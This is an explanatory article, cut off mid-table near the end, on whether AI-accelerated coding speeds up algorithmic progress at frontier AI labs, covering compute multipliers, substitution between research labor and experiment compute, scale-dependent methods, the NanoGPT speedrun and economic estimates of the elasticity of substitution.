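# Whether faster coding translates into faster algorithmic progress at frontier AI labs

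## How faster coding could speed up algorithmic progress

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models improve partly because the labs use more compute (the arithmetic that chips carry out) to train them, and partly because of algorithmic progress, which means that researchers find methods that reach a given capability with less compute.

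Since 2025 the labs have handed most of their programming to AI. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 the company's own model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If a shortage of programming time had been slowing the search for better methods, that search should now be much faster. Some people think it is, or soon will be. Others think the main limits are the chips available for experiments and the scale at which a lab can test an idea, so a lab with instant code would still find new methods at close to the old pace.

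### One idea through the research loop

Suppose a researcher suspects that filtering more low-quality web pages out of the training data would let the lab train an equally good model for less. She has a dozen other ideas, so she has to decide whether this one is worth a week of her time. Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill at making such choices and at drawing the right conclusions from results.

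Then she writes code for the filter, for training one small model on the filtered data and another on the old data, and for comparing the two. After debugging it, she submits the job to the lab's cluster, where it waits until chips come free, and the two models train for hours or days. The model trained on filtered data scores a little higher, but the difference could be noise, or the filter may have removed something useful that her test doesn't cover. If the gain looks real, she repeats the comparison with models ten times larger, then a hundred times larger, because some gains shrink or vanish as the training run grows. An idea that survives goes into the final training run, the large one that produces a model meant for release, where it has to work alongside every other change the lab's teams want to include. The chip time used for testing before that final run is called experiment compute,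 or sometimes R&D compute.

Coding tools help most with writing and debugging code. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, splits the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. (O\*NET is the standard catalog of American jobs and their tasks.) OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applied those headings to the text that the company's own coding agents produced. In January 2026, most of that text was research and infrastructure code. By August, the agents were producing more under every heading, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Over the six months to the summer, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

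For the researcher with the filter, days of programming might become an afternoon, and an agent can watch the run overnight and draw the plots. Agents give her little help in choosing an idea, and they don't shorten her wait for chips. She can quickly code more ideas while she waits, but each new experiment joins the same queue. Anthropic similarly says that writing the code and running the experiment take almost no human time but still use compute. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

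In August 2026, OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Faster coding could explain the increase if coding had been slowing researchers down, but so could greater access to compute, which OpenAI notes grew significantly over the same period.

Faster code can sometimes substitute for more chips, because it lets a lab run more experiments on the chips it has. With each release, Anthropic gives its new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, averaged a speedup of about 52x, while a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The gain at a real lab depends on how much its code can still be improved. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) guesses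 that such tuning might gain 20x over an early, careless version and perhaps 3x over a version many months old, and notes that nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. A test that starts from untuned code therefore probably overstates how much the model could speed up a lab's code.

### From a better method to a more capable model

Labs express the value of a method as a compute multiplier. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the term in the company's November 2026 video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train, a 4x multiplier lets the lab train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have taken 400. Multipliers compound, so two gains of 1.2x and one of 2x make 2.88x, and 100 physical units then do the work of 288. A lab's effective compute is its physical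 training compute times all its multipliers so far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that every frontier lab regularly finds multipliers, mostly around 1.2x, sometimes around 2x and occasionally around 10x.

A personal best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, is that these gains multiply to about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Amodei's own guess was about 4x. Both numbers are shaky because labs seldom disclose training compute and benchmarks stop being useful before anyone can follow them for long. There is also a dispute about what to count. The newsletter piece prefers the term "software progress", because much of the measured gain may come from better data, like the filter above, and less from new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further. It estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart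 from the Transformer design behind today's language models and its proper tuning, have brought less than 10x since 2018, or around 30% a year. That figure deserves some caution, since it comes from someone who admits to having no experience of training language models. The essay also describes a lab that uses its chips at 60% of their capacity. The lab buys more chips, the connections between them become a problem, and use drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back up to 60%. Someone inside the lab could fairly call that a 1.5x multiplier, but the lab is no more efficient than it was before the purchase. This kind of work involves a lot of programming, so faster coding may help a lab absorb new chips without adding anything to algorithmic progress.

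A speedup in coding produces a smaller speedup in model improvement. Writing code is one part of engineering, and engineering is one part of research labor, which also includes choosing experiments and interpreting them. Algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute as well as labor, and it accounts for only some of the growth in capability, since labs also train on more chips and buy more data. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that, at the start of April 2026, AI tools were speeding up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6x and overall progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x.

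### Substitutes and complements

How much a gain in labor speeds up algorithmic progress depends on whether labor can replace compute. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates the two extremes with everyday goods (Kwa 2026). Left and right shoes are complements, so someone with ten right shoes and a hundred left ones has ten pairs, and more left shoes won't help. Butter and margarine are substitutes, so a cook who runs out of one can use the other.

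Research labor can partly substitute for experiment compute, though each needs the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that researchers without compute can't find out which ideas work, and that without researchers, there are no experiments worth running. But a researcher with more time can design an experiment that needs less compute, or think longer and drop the ideas least likely to work before they reach the queue.

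Economists describe everything between the extremes with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short:

Y = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the rate of algorithmic progress, L is research labor and C is experiment compute, each measured against its present level, so that all three start at 1. The weight a sets how much labor matters at that starting point: 1% more labor brings a × 1% more progress. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1% dearer relative to labor, a lab that wants the most for its money shifts its ratio of labor to compute by σ percent. With σ near 0 the inputs behave like shoes. With σ above 1, either can largely stand in for the other. At exactly σ = 1 the exponent 1/ρ would mean dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the formula settles into a simpler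 one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = L^a × C^(1 − a)

If a = 0.55 and labor quadruples while compute stays fixed, Cobb-Douglas gives 2.14 times the current rate of progress. With σ = 2 the multiple is 2.40, with σ = 0.5 it is 1.70, and with σ = 0 it is 1, meaning no gain. The first three results are fairly close, but the gaps between them widen as labor grows. With σ = 0.5, even unlimited labor can't push progress past 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times its present rate, whereas Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling. Two people could therefore agree closely about how much coding tools speed up a lab this year and still disagree widely about what a million automated researchers would do.

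The same mathematics applies to a single researcher's time, with coding and all other work as the two inputs. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. If coding then becomes ten times faster and nothing else does, the researcher becomes 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as productive under Cobb-Douglas. If coding and other work are strict complements, the gain is about 1.8x and can't exceed 2x however fast coding gets, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

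Even if coding and other research tasks are strict complements, faster coding can speed up progress because researchers can spend the time they save on other tasks, such as reading results. But saved time doesn't give them more compute for experiments, so if labor and experiment compute are strict complements, extra labor alone doesn't speed up progress.

### What "4x more productive" can mean

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. A figure like this shouldn't be used in a formula until it is clear what it measures. Greenblatt distinguishes the possible meanings in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

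His model uses serial labor acceleration, which is the X at which a lab would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in exchange for all its staff working X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Parallel labor acceleration is instead how many times larger the staff would have to be to make up for losing the tools, with new people of similar skill and knowledge. A given number is worth much less as parallel acceleration than as serial acceleration. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the basic reason, which is that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the repeat is mostly worthless. Some research steps also depend on earlier results, so extra people can't start on them early.

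When asked how much AI helps them, many people estimate how much longer their current tasks would take without it. Greenblatt calls this current work acceleration, and it greatly overstates how much AI helps, because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks easier. Kwa reports that his METR colleagues now generate a lot of barely useful code that they would never write by hand, such as a tool that draws all the dependencies between the tasks in a project.

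A hypothetical week shows the size of the error. A researcher spends 35 hours on work that AI doesn't speed up and 5 hours directing agents that build extra tools. Building the tools by hand would have taken 100 hours, so the same work would have taken 135 hours without AI, 3.4 times as long. But if she values the tools only as much as 10 hours of her ordinary work, she did the equivalent of 45 hours of ordinary work in 40, a serial acceleration of about 1.1x. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought the gap at the labs was about this large, with a serial engineering speedup of about 1.6x, while people asked about the speedup on their current tasks might give answers from 3x to 20x.

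Raw agent activity is even harder to convert into a research speedup. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. This figure counts the hours agents were running, but does not show how many human hours they replaced, or which ones.

### Greenblatt's model with numbers

Greenblatt treats research labor and experiment compute as Cobb-Douglas inputs:

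algorithmic progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because a lab would go through the same research X times faster if everyone there worked X times faster and experiment compute also grew X times. The formula describes the pace at one moment and doesn't account for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. Greenblatt trusts it for increases of up to about 30x in either input.

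Now let labor become four times as fast while experiment compute stays put. Algorithmic progress speeds up by 4^0.55, about 2.15x. To get from there to AI progress as a whole, Greenblatt takes about two thirds of progress to be algorithmic and one third to come from larger training runs. Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so the two contributions simply add. The algorithmic two thirds now run 2.15 times as fast and the other third runs as before:

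2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Doubling the rate of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast as before, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That requires a labor acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, not measured values. He also calls labor exponents of 0.7 or 0.3 "somewhat plausible", and the choice matters a great deal. In each row below, experiment compute is fixed and algorithms account for two thirds of progress.

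| Exponent on labor | Algorithmic progress at 4x labor | Overall progress at 4x labor | Labor acceleration needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.35x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.65x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The two-thirds share matters less. Greenblatt's range of 60% to 80% moves the overall figure at 4x labor only between about 1.7x and 1.9x.

Anthropic seems to hold a view near the top row, or below it. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanies the model, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than it was then observing. If "uplift" there means the 4x from the staff poll, and if that 4x is serial labor acceleration, the requirement is 40x, which corresponds to a labor exponent of about 0.25 in Greenblatt's formula. Greenblatt thinks 40x would yield much more than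 a doubling. More likely, the poll measured something looser than serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess at the time was about 1.75x for research engineering alone and 1.55x for all labor. With 1.55x, the formula gives algorithmic progress about 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.18 times as fast.

One argument for a sizeable labor exponent is a thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It describes a lab with the same total compute as a current one but far fewer researchers and far less time to work in. They argue that anyone who expects that lab to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to make much more. This is persuasive about the present balance of labor and compute, but it assumes that adding labor speeds up progress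 about as much as losing labor slows it. If labor and compute are complements, adding labor has a smaller effect. With σ = 0.5 and the same weight of 0.55 in the CES formula, a lab with a quarter of the labor falls to 38% of its old pace, while a lab with four times the labor gains only 70%.

All of these figures assume fixed experiment compute, which is not the case at any frontier lab. Kwa estimates that compute grows about 3x a year, which with an exponent of 0.45 is enough to raise research input by about 1.6x a year on its own. Tadepalli also points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments, because each chip can be used to test better ideas. A lab that speeds up its coding will therefore tend to add experiment compute at the same time, making it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the resulting progress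 the faster coding caused.

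## Whether algorithmic gains appear only at large scale

The researcher's data filter could be one of the ideas whose gains vanish as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited in the research group Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), reports that filtering helps at small amounts of compute, but that a lab with enough compute does best with no filtering at all. The effect of faster coding on progress depends partly on how many such questions small tests can settle.

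### Two changes behind most of the measured gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Pre-training is the first, general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the methods behind that gain.

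They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, the numbers a model learns. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Moving normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, from after each layer to before it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Using the AdamW optimizer, a rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of data, instead of plain gradient descent cut it by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17.

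These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate results for the four components that distinguish the modern Transformer from a 2017-style one gives 3.55x, but reverting all four together made only a 1.33x difference. The team compares reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. A lab that estimates its total gain by removing methods one at a time and multiplying the results will therefore overstate it.

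Before the Transformer, language models were usually LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry what they have read in a fixed-size memory. The modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues then added other papers' estimates of the gains from better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. This brought the total efficiency gain to about 76x, far short of 22,000x.

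They looked for the rest in how the gains change with scale. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and fitted a curve to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is roughly the loss that no model can get below on that text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the Transformer's loss falls faster, the LSTM needs a growing multiple of the Transformer's compute to match it. Setting the two losses equal shows that this multiple grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times as large with every tenfold increase in compute. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later refinements save roughly the same fraction of compute at any scale and count as scale-independent.

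The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing extra compute between more parameters and more training data. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, parameters grow as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is compute. In their 2022 Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best split is about C^0.45 for parameters and C^0.55 for data. The two rules give similar models at modest amounts of compute, but as compute grows, the Kaplan rule gives models that are increasingly too large for the amount of data they are trained on. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules using the published Chinchilla curves, without training any models themselves. Their formula gives about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP (arithmetic operations), 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and a little over 9x at 2 × 10^23.

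In the first version of the paper, the team extended the fitted curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they took as the 2025 frontier. According to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the paper, the scale-independent innovations together gave under 10x, less than 10% of the total gain, and the two scale-dependent changes gave 91%. These shares are on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. The totals have changed a good deal since, partly because the team moved the endpoint from 2025 to 2023.

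| Version of the paper | Endpoint | Total gain | Scale-dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2025 | 21,400x | 91% |
| Abstract for the ICML conference | 2023 | 6,930x | close to 90% |
| Revised text | 2023 | 3,360x | 88% |

The totals are too uncertain to rely on. The final experiments took three days on eight 2017-era V100 chips, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extrapolate more than five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the 3,360x gain could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curve held fixed at a compute level that the team tested. The two big changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

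Ho and colleagues had also considered changing exponents but judged the effect negligible, because allowing for it barely improved their model's fit. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since moved toward the opposite view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that scaling up a few methods explains much of the measured progress but objects to the long extrapolation and the thin treatment of data. Ho thinks better data more naturally explains why capabilities kept rising in the year before that piece without much growth in training compute.

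The list of tested methods is also short. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* named more than a dozen methods used in recent Chinese models that the team had not tested. One of the authors replied that the paper deliberately stops at 2023. Forethought points to an error in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of about 2x, but later papers estimate 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP, with the gain still growing. Those two estimates disagree, but if either is roughly right, even more of the progress depends on scale.

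### What this does to the value of faster coding

When a method's advantage grows with compute, a lab can appear to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their algorithmic efficiency improves about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't improve when measured against ordinary Transformers.

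This changes the arithmetic for a coding speedup. Forethought compares the 21,400x gain with what the same methods would have delivered if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, which is 155x. On a logarithmic scale that is half, so the doubling time goes from about 7 months to about 13. Greenblatt's formula credits two thirds of overall progress to algorithms. Suppose half of that in fact comes from running old ideas on more chips. Researchers who work four times as fast then speed up only a third of overall progress, and the total rises to

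1/3 × 2.15 + 2/3 ≈ 1.4

times its old pace, not 1.75 times. The adjustment is probably too harsh for a lab today. The half comes from pre-training alone, and most of it reflects one switch of architecture in 2017. Gains from data and from later stages of training may depend on scale much less, or much more. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, works poorly below some size, but admits that there is no conclusive evidence.

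Mertens and colleagues analyzed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), scale alone explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, while proprietary techniques and algorithmic advances mattered considerably away from it. This is weak evidence about the role of labor, since the companies with the most chips also tend to have the most researchers.

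### How much compute the successful ideas used

An idea that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations from the published recipes of two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

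Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most are ways of splitting a model across many chips without changing the mathematics, so a short run is enough to show that they work, though it may need a large cluster. One, a scheme for training on many GPUs at once, used hardware equal to nearly 500 H100s, the chip that most labs were buying in 2023 and 2024. Faster coding probably helps most directly with this kind of work, which is almost all programming.

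Barnett mainly asked how far governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s per research team. Researchers facing a cap would also have used compute more sparingly, so it might have blocked fewer innovations than these estimates imply.

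However, counting innovations gives a tweak the same weight as the Transformer, and Barnett suggests weighting them by their gains in future work. Barnett's table includes both of the changes that dominate in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, and they used very different amounts of compute. The experiments for the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and every model was trained on one machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla study used about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much.

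The Transformer took little compute to find because its advantage was already visible in small models, at about 6x even at 10^15 FLOP. The Kaplan rule's mistake made almost no difference until training runs became very large, so a small experiment could not have exposed it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly guesses that the correction took until 2022 because the error mattered little before then and finding it required many huge training runs. So scale dependence alone doesn't mean an idea takes a lot of compute to discover. It matters more whether the idea's advantage shows up at sizes researchers have the compute to test.

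The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations also grew, by about 2.5x a year among those that used a meaningful amount. Several from 2024 took more than 10^23 FLOP. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which is still 10 to 100 times less compute than a frontier training run used in 2025. The increase doesn't prove that newer ideas need more compute, because Barnett finds that researchers with bigger clusters run bigger experiments.

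DeepSeek was short of chips. Its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, against 30.8 million hours on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the most effective methods behind DeepSeek-V3 were nevertheless ones that work best at scale. The shortage pushed DeepSeek to find efficient methods, but finding them took a lot of compute. Two of its own architectural changes are among the most compute-intensive entries in Barnett's table, at 1.2 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

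Barnett could count only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, most of the later testing at larger scale, and everything that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep to themselves. The table also doesn't record working hours, so it can show that a good idea needed few chips, but not how much labor it took or how many bad ideas the researchers tried first.

### A contest on eight chips

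In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a GPT-2-sized model of about 124 million parameters to a set loss as fast as they can on the same hardware, eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. In April 2026, METR classified every record by how original the idea was and where it came from.

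Shallow and moderate ideas, from a library upgrade to a retuned batch-size schedule, produced about 21x of the 31x speedup. Because speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs account for only about 1.5x, and the shallow and moderate ones for close to 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Contestants got 6.7x by importing known techniques, 3.0x by adapting them, and only 1.6x by inventing new ones. Switching to a newly released attention library alone cut the time at that point by about 30%. People with more time or better coding tools could plausibly find more changes of this sort.

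The 31x may be a poor measure of the return on extra labor, though, because most of it came early. By January 2025 the record was already near 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The contest gained 15x in its first eight months, mostly by catching up with published research, and about 2x in the following fourteen. A frontier lab has no comparable stock of outside ideas to import, so the later period is the better guide to its position. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the contestants were still solving the same small problem, with fewer gains left to find each month.

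*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) attributes almost all of the algorithmic gains to a reduction in the arithmetic that training needs, rather than to better use of the chips. In two analyses that METR cites, efficiency on this task improved by about 1.6x to 1.7x a year over the longer period since GPT-2 came out in 2019. Ho and colleagues estimated about 2.8x a year for the field as a whole. The field's rate would be higher if larger runs got more out of the same ideas, but the periods and methods differ too much for the comparison to be strong evidence of this.

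METR found four records in the contest that credit an AI agent alongside a person, all set between late 2025 and early 2026, and rated none of them deep. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had spotted. METR warns that these records don't show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since there are only four and recent human records look much the same. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on the speedrun and published about 10,000 of their run logs. It found the agents very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Those agents are now some generations old, and newer ones may do better.

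Like Barnett's table, the speedrun also doesn't record failed attempts, and nobody counted the compute that contestants used across all their experiments. A single run now takes about 11 chip-minutes, so a contestant with a modest budget can try thousands of variants. The contest fixes the size of each experiment but not the number, so it can't separate the contribution of labor from that of trial and error with many small runs.

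### Finding an idea and confirming it

Muon is the speedrun's best evidence that algorithmic gains can be discovered with little compute. Like AdamW, it is an optimizer, but it reshapes each update to a layer's parameters so that no single direction dominates the change. A contestant introduced it in the third record, on a model that is tiny by frontier standards. It was later used in GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large models from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. The commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates its gain at about 2x, as much as AdamW's over plain gradient descent.

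However, Moonshot had to modify Muon to train Kimi K2. Its version, MuonClip, adds a step that stops training from becoming unstable. With it, the company trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read, without any sudden jumps in loss. Someone working on eight chips could discover Muon, but not the instability that needed fixing in a run of that size.

Barnett's table has a small example of the same need for compute. In 2022, researchers published fill-in-the-middle, a method that trains a model to complete missing text between two passages, after experiments that took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Two years later, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to validate the method for its own models, more than the original experiments took, even though the method was already public.

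Small tests can make a method look better or worse than it would at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." In the small-scale experiments described in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, methods that depend on large compute gave minimal benefit or hurt performance. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 3.5x from combining methods that don't depend on scale. A lab that ran only small tests would tend to keep modest improvements like these and discard some of the ones that matter most. With more or faster researchers, it would make this mistake more often.

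Instead of testing every change at full size, labs can save compute by training several small models of increasing size and extending the curve, as Gundlach and colleagues did. This works well enough for a change as large as the Transformer, because the lab only needs to know which design is better, and any plausible slope favors the Transformer. But most of the compute multipliers Amodei described are around 1.2x, and a small error in the slope can make a gain of that size look like a loss.

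Suppose a lab can run 20 large tests in a quarter, and one idea in ten looks promising in a small test. If its researchers code 200 ideas, all 20 promising ones get a large test. If coding tools let them code 2,000, the lab has 200 promising ideas but can still run only 20 large tests. It gains by picking the best 20 of the 200, but only as far as small results predict large ones. If small results don't help rank the promising ideas, the extra coding adds nothing that quarter, and the lab spends more on small tests.

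More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026. Even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100x at today's scale, so finding it would take little research taste. A lab running only small experiments would need more skill to find the same idea. Estimates of how well labor can replace compute therefore depend on whether they count only a lab's total experiment compute, or also how many near-frontier experiments that compute allows.

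## Estimating whether research labor can replace experiment compute

Economists usually estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, from how firms change their mix of inputs when prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried this for frontier labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers depending on whether they measured total experiment compute or the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support.

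### What four labs bought

Their data cover Google DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each lab and year, they needed the headcount, wage, price of compute and amount of research compute.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from sales staff. For DeepMind, and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, they divided the staff costs in the financial statements by the headcount to get an average wage. They estimated the other wages from job postings, news reports and sites such as Glassdoor. For the price of compute, they took the rental rate of the chips each lab was probably using at the time, adjusted for the chips' speed.

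Research compute was the hardest to estimate because the paper had no direct figures for it. The paper added up the training compute of the models each lab produced in a year and took a third of the total, based on a report in The Information that OpenAI spent about a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. It applied this ratio to every lab in every year.

They then assumed that a lab picks the cheapest mix of labor and compute that gets a given amount of research done. Under the CES formula, this implies:

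ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

The elasticity σ is the slope of a line relating the log of research compute per employee, ln(K/H), to the log of the wage relative to the price of compute, ln(w/r). Each lab has its own constant, so the slope reflects changes within labs over time rather than fixed differences between them. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When compute became 1% cheaper relative to wages, labs used about 2.6% more compute per employee, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

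This version treats a unit of research compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models a lab trains. If some methods show their value only at large scale, a lab with bigger models also needs bigger experiments. So Whitfill and Wu ran the regression again with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of research compute. They defined that number as research compute divided by training compute, times a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, the factor is 1,000. The change adds one term to the regression, for training compute T:

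ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

This time, the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute, was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The CES formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which neither input can replace the other.

### How one change flips the answer

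The same purchases can support both results. In a hypothetical example, a lab's cost per researcher stays the same over some years, while compute becomes ten times cheaper and the lab's frontier training runs become 100 times larger.

| | Early year | Late year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a researcher | $500,000 | $500,000 | none |
| Price of a unit of compute | $100 | $10 | a tenth |
| Units of compute per researcher | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100x |
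| Units needed for a near-frontier experiment | 500 | 50,000 | 100x |
| Price of a near-frontier experiment | $50,000 | $500,000 | 10x |
| Near-frontier experiments per researcher | 2 | 2 | none |

If the input is raw compute, its price fell tenfold relative to a researcher's wage and the lab bought 100 times as much per researcher. That gives σ = ln 100 / ln 10 = 2, so compute and labor look like substitutes. If the input is near-frontier experiments, the price of one rose tenfold relative to the wage and the lab still bought two per researcher, so σ is 0. In both accounts, the lab's compute bill rose from a fifth of its wage bill to twice its wage bill. The lab may have bought more compute because it was cheaper, or it may have had to spend more to keep its researchers supplied with useful experiments.

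The data can't settle which account is right. The near-frontier estimate suffers most from the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, because it means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. A steady share of a half or a tenth would not affect the result, since the equation's constant would absorb the difference, but a share that changed over the years would bias it. The assumption also means that once training compute is in the equation, only headcount is left to explain. The −0.10 therefore reflects little more than the fact that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount hardly changed with relative prices.

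The baseline result is also fragile. Using only data from 2020 on lowers σ to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make labor and compute complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar. The sample has only 27 observations, and the labs were scaling up throughout. If they bought more chips regardless of price because they had learned that bigger models work better, the regression wrongly counts those purchases as a response to price.

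Whitfill and Wu estimated σ to judge whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as extra research effort more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, the fixed chips limit research effort, however many automated researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

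### Davidson's case for a late bottleneck

Epoch AI had earlier argued that compute would stop such an explosion early. It had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it cited one for labor and capital in American manufacturing, about 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates the maximum pace of algorithmic progress for different values of σ when compute stays fixed and labor grows without limit. He gives labor and compute equal weight at the start. The table also shows the same formula's results for smaller increases in labor.

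| σ | Pace with 4x labor | Pace with 1,000x labor | Ceiling |
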